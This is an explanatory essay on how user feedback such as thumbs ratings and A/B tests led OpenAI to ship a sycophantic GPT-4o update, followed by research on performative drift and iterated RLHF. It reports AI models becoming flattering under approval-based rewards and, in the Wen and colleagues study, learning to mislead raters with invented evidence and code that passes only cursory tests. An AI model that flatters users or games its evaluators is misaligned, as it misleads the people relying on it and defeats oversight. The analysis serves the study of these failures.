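OpenAI tested the combined model first with offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The measures included thumbs, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH stood out among a handful of candidates. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

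The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs reward because it also used thumbs. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and people then rate that model highly in the test. Choosing the most popular of several candidates adds to this effect. It could have selected the most flattering one even if OpenAI had trained none of them on thumbs.

Users may also have liked HH for its other improvements, since added flattery didn't raise ratings in Naveed and Fain's experiments. Either way, the test could show that people liked HH but not whether it was sycophantic.

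The other evidence came from what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Staff who design the model's behaviour and know the company's written principles for it well spend significant time talking to each candidate model. Their impressions were the closest thing OpenAI had to considered judgments, although nobody judged the model's advice after living with its consequences.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in validating users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had identified the problem fairly precisely before the launch. In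 both accounts, the users' response was the deciding factor in the launch, which OpenAI has called the wrong decision.

### Why the user data looked stronger

OpenAI hasn't published the size of the test or the number of uneasy testers, but invented figures can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose users rate 100,000 answers from each version, and 82% of the new version's ratings and 80% of the old version's are thumbs-up. That two-point lead is more than ten times its standard error. Suppose also that five of eight testers say the new version feels off. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all such testers who would say the same runs from about 24% to 91%.

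The first result precisely measures only how often people press a button, and the testers were worried about something else. It will still seem far stronger in a launch meeting.

The user data also came in the units OpenAI used to judge its success. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company by April 2025. There was no such scale for an expert's unease, so nobody could say what level was too high.

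### What a rule fixed in advance would need

A developer can decide before an A/B test how much weight to give testers' warnings. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw that users don't notice at first, and testers are uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 10% of sound ones. If testers are uneasy about an update, the chance that it is flawed rises from 10% to 40%. If flawed and sound updates win A/B tests equally often, a win doesn't change that chance. But if the flaw is flattery that users enjoy, so flawed updates win 80% of their tests and sound ones win 50%, a win raises the chance to 52%.

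The decision also depends on how much harm each choice would do. If releasing a flawed update would do five times as much harm as postponing a launch, the developer should postpone whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds 20%. In this example, a good A/B result can't offset the warning, because it isn't evidence against that kind of flaw.

To apply such a rule, a developer would need a record of past warnings and how those updates turned out. Without one, the 60% and 10% are guesses. OpenAI had released only five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so its record would have had to include rejected candidates as well. Testers would also have to write down their verdicts before seeing the A/B results.

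One reasonable objection to giving testers a veto is that they are a small group with professional tastes and might dislike a change of tone that does users no harm. A warning from them could instead trigger a closer check. For instance, reviewers could read 200 random conversations from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and mark those in which the chatbot gave undeserved praise or agreement. At five minutes per conversation, this would take about 33 hours. If the share of marked conversations rose from 15% to 30%, the difference would be more than three times its standard error. The developer could decide beforehand how large an increase to accept.

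### How strong is the case against the thumbs?

OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a firmer internal conclusion that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they report no measurements supporting it.

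No published ablation separates the effect of the thumbs reward from the effects of the rest of the update. A full test of the three changes would compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination. Removing only the thumbs reward would at least show whether the other changes were enough to cause the problem.

OpenAI later published much better evidence about a different habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs from the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher. The habit had also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions.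 A similar audit of the April update could compare how the thumbs reward and the primary reward scored flattering and plain answers to the same prompts.

Outside research supports parts of OpenAI's explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three preference datasets were. Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a modest gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. On such claims, annotators recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points. The datasets contain different conversations, which may explain some of the contrast, but the results suggest that user votes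 can favour agreement most when the user's claim is invalid, and that collecting judgments differently may avoid this.

Feedback isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. None of the three was trained on ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings, so the study doesn't rule out OpenAI's reward as a cause. The findings fit the company's account quite well, because a model that already tends to flatter will do so more when the reward restraining it loses influence.

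### How OpenAI has used feedback since

In the first post, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it added sycophancy tests to the release process and proposed an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. This gave testers' concerns a formal role, but OpenAI did not say how serious a concern had to be to block a launch, nor did it promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

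Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't say what had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether thumbs still contribute to the reward. OpenAI also said it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. HH had done well on daily returns, so that measure can also favour a sycophantic model.

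According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and trained GPT-5 on those scores. In offline tests, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. The figures from live traffic are more useful, because a model trained on a score can learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic. OpenAI's A/B test in April had missed the problem, but this time the company measured sycophancy in random samples of answers from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying ones.

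OpenAI still uses user signals to train the router, which chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question. The training is continuous and draws on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. If users' preferences favour flattery, the router could send people to the more flattering model, although this would not directly change what either model writes.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites research from two universities that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o.

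OpenAI has also used user reactions as a warning sign. On its Alignment Blog, OpenAI describes having AI judges search past conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged, then examine whether ChatGPT had contributed. This search would miss people whom flattery had made happier, so it can't replace a random sample.

For mental health, OpenAI now relies on expensive judgments to set the standard. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test built with more than 80 licensed experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently wrote criteria for each of 1,215 synthetic conversations, and a third reviewed them. A language model then applied the criteria, so the experts' work could be used to grade many answers. The researchers also consulted 44 people who had used AI for emotional support, but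 only about non-acute conversations, and concluded that their views could complement clinical guidance but not replace it.

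## How cheap feedback changes while a model is trained on it

How many reactions a developer should buy for each considered judgment depends on how well the reactions predict the judgments. A developer can measure this before training, on answers from the starting model, but training may change it. Meta's chatbot, for instance, learned to get heart reactions by saying goodbye. This kind of change is called performative drift. In *output drift*, the policy produces different answers while people keep judging by the same standards. In *rater drift*, using the chatbot changes people's standards, so they give the same answer a different reaction or a different considered judgment.

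### A correlation that changes sign

Suppose answers vary in quality and, independently, in warmth, and that

reaction = quality + warmth

considered judgment = quality − ½ × warmth

People enjoy warmth at first but later find that it cost them something, such as a correction they needed to hear. If V_Q and V_W are the variances of quality and warmth, the correlation between reaction and considered judgment is

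(V_Q − V_W/2) / √((V_Q + V_W) × (V_Q + V_W/4))

| | Variance of quality | Variance of warmth | Correlation | Change in judgment per extra point of reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | +0.7 |
| After training | 0.25 | 1 | −0.32 | −0.2 |

Training could cause this by eliminating most poor answers, leaving warmth as the main difference between the rest. This is pure output drift, because both formulas stay the same. Yet after training, a developer who picks the answer with the better reaction will on average pick the worse answer.

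Training also makes the earlier allocation wrong. With a budget of 10,000 units and a cost ratio of 100, the square-root rule gives about 90 considered judgments and 1,045 reactions. Before training, the combined estimate has 53% of the variance of an estimate from 100 considered judgments alone. After training, the same purchases give 101% of that variance even if the developer recalculates the weight on the reactions, and 308% if the developer keeps the old weight of 0.7. The estimate is still unbiased as long as the considered judgments come from a random sample of the new answers.

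Rater drift changes the formulas. If people come to trust the chatbot and check less, the reaction might become half of quality, plus warmth. The correlation would then fall from 0.76 to 0.51 even on the original answers.

Signals also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an influx of new users. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this intrinsic drift.

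### When repeated retraining settles down

The obvious remedy is to collect labels on the new answers and retrain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) shows when repeated retraining converges. One of its examples is a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

Let θ stand for the parameters of a predictive model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use, and ℓ for the loss. The *performative risk* is

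PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. For a chatbot, θ describes the reward model, and the new data are people's labels on answers from the policy trained against that reward model.

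Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the simplest case, predicting one number with squared error, γ equals β, so the distance shrinks whenever ε is below 1.

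Suppose θ is the number of points a reward model adds for a warm answer. After each round, the developer measures how much extra warmth is worth in the new chatbot's answers and sets θ to that value. The warmer the chatbot already is, the less more warmth is worth. Starting from θ = 0:

- If the worth is 6 − 0.5θ, θ goes 0, 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75 and settles at 4.
- If the worth is 6 − 1.5θ, θ goes 0, 6, −3, 10.5, −9.75 and never settles.

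The second rule does have a stable value, 2.4, but retraining overshoots it by more each time.

Sometimes there is no stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a random mixture of models can be stable in such cases. In this example, an equal mixture of the predictions 0.49 and 0.5 has an average squared error of about 0.255, and no single prediction could have an error below 0.25 on the resulting data. For a chatbot, using a mixture would mean giving different versions to different users. Existing algorithms may need many deployments to find a mixture, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026),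 and a developer would have to pay for labels after each one.

A stable model is also not necessarily optimal. Suppose a model predicts whether users will return, and the true chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 75%, because the true chance is then also 75%. But a prediction of 83% has a lower performative risk (0.183 compared with 0.188), because it raises the true chance to 77%, which makes users easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that a developer can check stability by retraining one model, whereas proving optimality requires comparing the model with every other model.

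Neither property shows that a chatbot is good. A stable reward model trained on reactions may accurately predict how people react to a chatbot that flatters everybody. To be stable with respect to considered judgments, the reward model has to be trained on considered judgments of the answers it leads the chatbot to give. Those judgments may be available only for some users, such as those who followed the advice. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the cases with labels can undermine convergence, and proposes a modified objective that keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable one.

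### Four rounds with an unchanging labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the closest test of repeated retraining for chatbots. Iterated RLHF repeats the whole process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using comparisons of the latest policy's answers each time.

The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, and the main reward models had 70 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human labeller. In each of four rounds, it compared answers the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons, optimized the policy against it with PPO, and had the simulated labeller score the policy on 2,000 other instructions. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

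In the first round, the labeller's scores collapsed once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from the starting model, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, this no longer happened, provided that the policy restarted from the original model each time. This was true whether the reward model was trained on all four rounds' comparisons, only the latest round's, or an equal-sized sample from all rounds. Training on all the comparisons gave the highest scores.

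In the version that used only the latest comparisons, the fourth reward model trained on no more data than the first but still prevented the collapse, which suggests that fresh labels helped. Lambert likewise reports that comparisons from the current family of models matter for effective RLHF. But Wolf and colleagues did not test collecting all the labels in the first round, so the experiment doesn't show how much better it is to spread them out.

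Pooling was safe here because every comparison came from the same labeller. Banerjee and colleagues pooled human and synthetic preferences, which can disagree systematically. If raters drift, their old and new labels could also disagree systematically.

The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. The reward model's average score came close to the labeller's, but their scores diverged again as the policy moved further from the starting model. An average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones that training favours.

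Early damage was hard to undo. When each policy continued from the previous one instead of restarting, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier policies led to steady improvement but could not fix the worst runs. Restarting was the most reliable method, though it discards useful progress.

Wolf and colleagues note that the convergence theorem generally doesn't apply to this procedure, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy. For example, suppose the starting model writes warm and plain answers equally often, and the reward model's score for warm ones rises by 0.1. Under the earlier formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, the share of warm answers rises from 50% to 73% if the penalty weight λ is 0.1, but only to 52.5% if it is 1. A heavier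 penalty therefore makes retraining more likely to converge, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

Because the simulated labeller never changed, the experiment tests only output drift. The labeller's preferences were also the standard for judging the reward model, so the only errors were the reward model's mistakes in imitating them. If the labeller had favoured flattery, further rounds would have trained the reward model to imitate that preference more accurately.

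### People who approved more wrong answers

For human raters, the best-known evidence of output drift is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. Its cheap labels were judgments made under a time limit. In one task, people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. People without time limits had established the correct answers to the reading questions and written the full set of tests for the programs.

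The researchers recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 programming students, and compared a model before and after RLHF. They trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model for that task and once with a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. The percentages of wrong answers that people approved were:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
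| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved. People didn't know which version they were judging and put at least as much effort into judging the trained version as the untrained one. The trained reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people tried.

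In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the earlier paper's code. They found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

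They repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they brought back the shortened stories and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original result.

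The original researchers reply in a version of the post *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans* on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies also shorten their inputs, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their description of the effect as unintended.

The re-examination did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off. The original measurements therefore still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it has trained on weak signals, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is in well-built systems. They fit the result from the simulated shop, where a false claim was impossible to spot without the product table. A developer should give raters and reward models the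 information they need to recognise a correct answer before paying for more labels.

### When the raters change

Wen and colleagues' raters judged each question only once, so their study offers little evidence of how months of use affect people's standards. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to create five versions, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to them.

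After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people with a warm chatbot had grown tired of it and people with a cold one had come to like it more. A developer who trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold versions throughout the month, so a question about helpfulness would have been a more stable quick signal.

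By contrast, people reported more sadness at the end of conversations as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper with warmer chatbots. Yet a month of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health, so a growing wish to come back is weak evidence that a chatbot is doing people good. The chatbots didn't change during the study, so it isolates rater drift but doesn't show how that drift interacts with training.

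Raters' beliefs about a model can also change the labels they give. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video about what the model could do significantly shifted participants' preferences. The paper recommends collecting preferences during training and showing raters typical behaviour from the current policy each time. Unrepresentative examples could steer the labels towards a result the developer wants.

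*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses both kinds of drift operating together. In its model, users choose among a system's outputs, the system retrains on the choices, and users' tastes move towards whatever it now produces. If the system trains only on the chosen outputs, any output that starts with a large enough lead can end up as the only one left.

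For example, suppose 55% of a chatbot's answers are warm and 45% plain, users choose from many candidates, and their tastes match the latest version's mix. The share of warm answers, calculated with Wei and colleagues' formulas and a moderate setting for how consistently users choose, rises to 57%, 61%, 66% and 73% in the first four rounds and reaches 99% after nine. If warm answers had started at 45%, they would have almost disappeared. The final mix therefore reflects the starting mix more than what users originally wanted.

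Wei and colleagues proved that mixing in enough data from a fixed source leads to the same outcome from any starting point. In the example, if half the training data came from a fixed set with equal numbers of warm and plain answers, the share of warm answers would return to 50%. Careful labels from people who don't use the chatbot could help decide what goes in the fixed set. However, tastes can also move away from what a model produces, as they did among people with warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' study. The tastes of people with cold chatbots moved towards what the model produced.

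### Telling the kinds of drift apart

To detect drift, a developer needs every round to include answers that receive both a reaction and a considered judgment. Some of these answers should come from the current policy, and the rest should be a fixed set of old answers, whose ratings can reveal changes in the raters. The developer can also keep a random group of users on the old version to separate the new version's influence on people from changes that would have happened anyway.

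| Where the link between reactions and judgments has changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only on new answers | Output drift |
| On old answers too, but only among users of the new version | Rater drift |
| On old answers in both groups | Intrinsic drift |

Large changes take few labels to detect. With 20 paired labels in each round, a fall in correlation from 0.76 to −0.32 is nearly four times its standard error. Detecting a fall from 0.76 to 0.60 at twice its standard error takes about 90 pairs per round, which would use almost the whole 10,000-unit budget every round. The developer should also track the average gap between reactions and judgments, because a uniform increase in leniency wouldn't affect the correlation.

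A random sample may contain few of the answers that the reward model scores least accurately. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest sampling the highest-scoring answers more often and giving each one less weight to compensate. If the reward model's scores on those answers rise from round to round while considered judgments of them do not, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors.

Gower-Winter and colleagues developed a test for drift caused by a model's own predictions. The test temporarily replaces those predictions with fixed ones, 1 for some groups of items and 0 for others, and swaps them at regular intervals. If items of a certain kind become more common whenever they get a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. Longer intervals made real effects easier to detect. But the test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without any such effect, and all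 the data had artificial drift. A developer could adapt the test by switching random groups of users between a warmer and a plainer chatbot, though lasting changes in users' tastes would make the two harder to compare.

### Holding back labels for later rounds

A developer can't buy all the necessary labels in advance, because the answers to be judged don't exist yet. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out more generally that a model's effect on the data is unknown until somebody deploys it. They also show that if the data changes smoothly, data from one model provides information about similar models. Old labels therefore lose value gradually as the model changes.

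A simple calculation shows how much to hold back. Suppose the developer needs to know the average gap between reactions and considered judgments in each of four rounds. For a single answer, the gap has a standard deviation of s. Between rounds, the average gap moves up or down at random by a typical amount d. If the developer estimates it from n answers labelled k rounds ago, the expected squared error is

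s²/n + k × d²

More labels reduce the first term but not the second. The table shows the typical error in percentage points for 400 considered judgments, with s at 50 points and d at 5. In the last two rows, the developer combines old and new labels, giving older ones less weight.

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 in round 1 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
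| 100 per round, using only the latest | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 per round, combined | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 160 in round 1, then 80 per round, combined | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

The last plan has the lowest average squared error, by a small margin. It makes sense to spend somewhat more of the budget on early labels because they remain partly useful later. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that early spending helps. If the gap moved by less than about 2.4 points per round, spending everything in the first round would beat an equal split.

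Assuming that the gap moves randomly is optimistic, because a policy in training moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, so the gap may grow in the same direction every round. If it grew steadily by 5 points per round, the first plan's error in round 4 would be about 15 points instead of 9. The developer won't know in advance how much the gap will move, but can estimate this by labelling a small random sample after the first round and then decide how quickly to spend the rest of the budget.

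Experiments partly support holding labels back. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on its own evaluations of its answers to reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose and then dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems prevented the drop. So a few reliable labels can stabilise long training, but the experiment didn't compare spreading them out with using them all at the start.

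Xu and colleagues compared collecting human labels in one batch with collecting them in several, and several batches did up to 4.2% better after four rounds. But the pool of answer pairs stayed the same throughout, so the benefit came from choosing later pairs with a better reward model rather than from keeping up with a changing policy. Smaller batches brought no clear further gain, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches, since each extra one takes more computing time and another wait for the annotators.

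Waiting is a bigger problem when a considered judgment takes a week. Cursor can update its programming model every five hours, so a judgment that arrived after a week would be about a version roughly 34 updates old. A chatbot developer could freeze a version at intervals, collect considered judgments of its answers, and limit how much the model changes before those judgments arrive.
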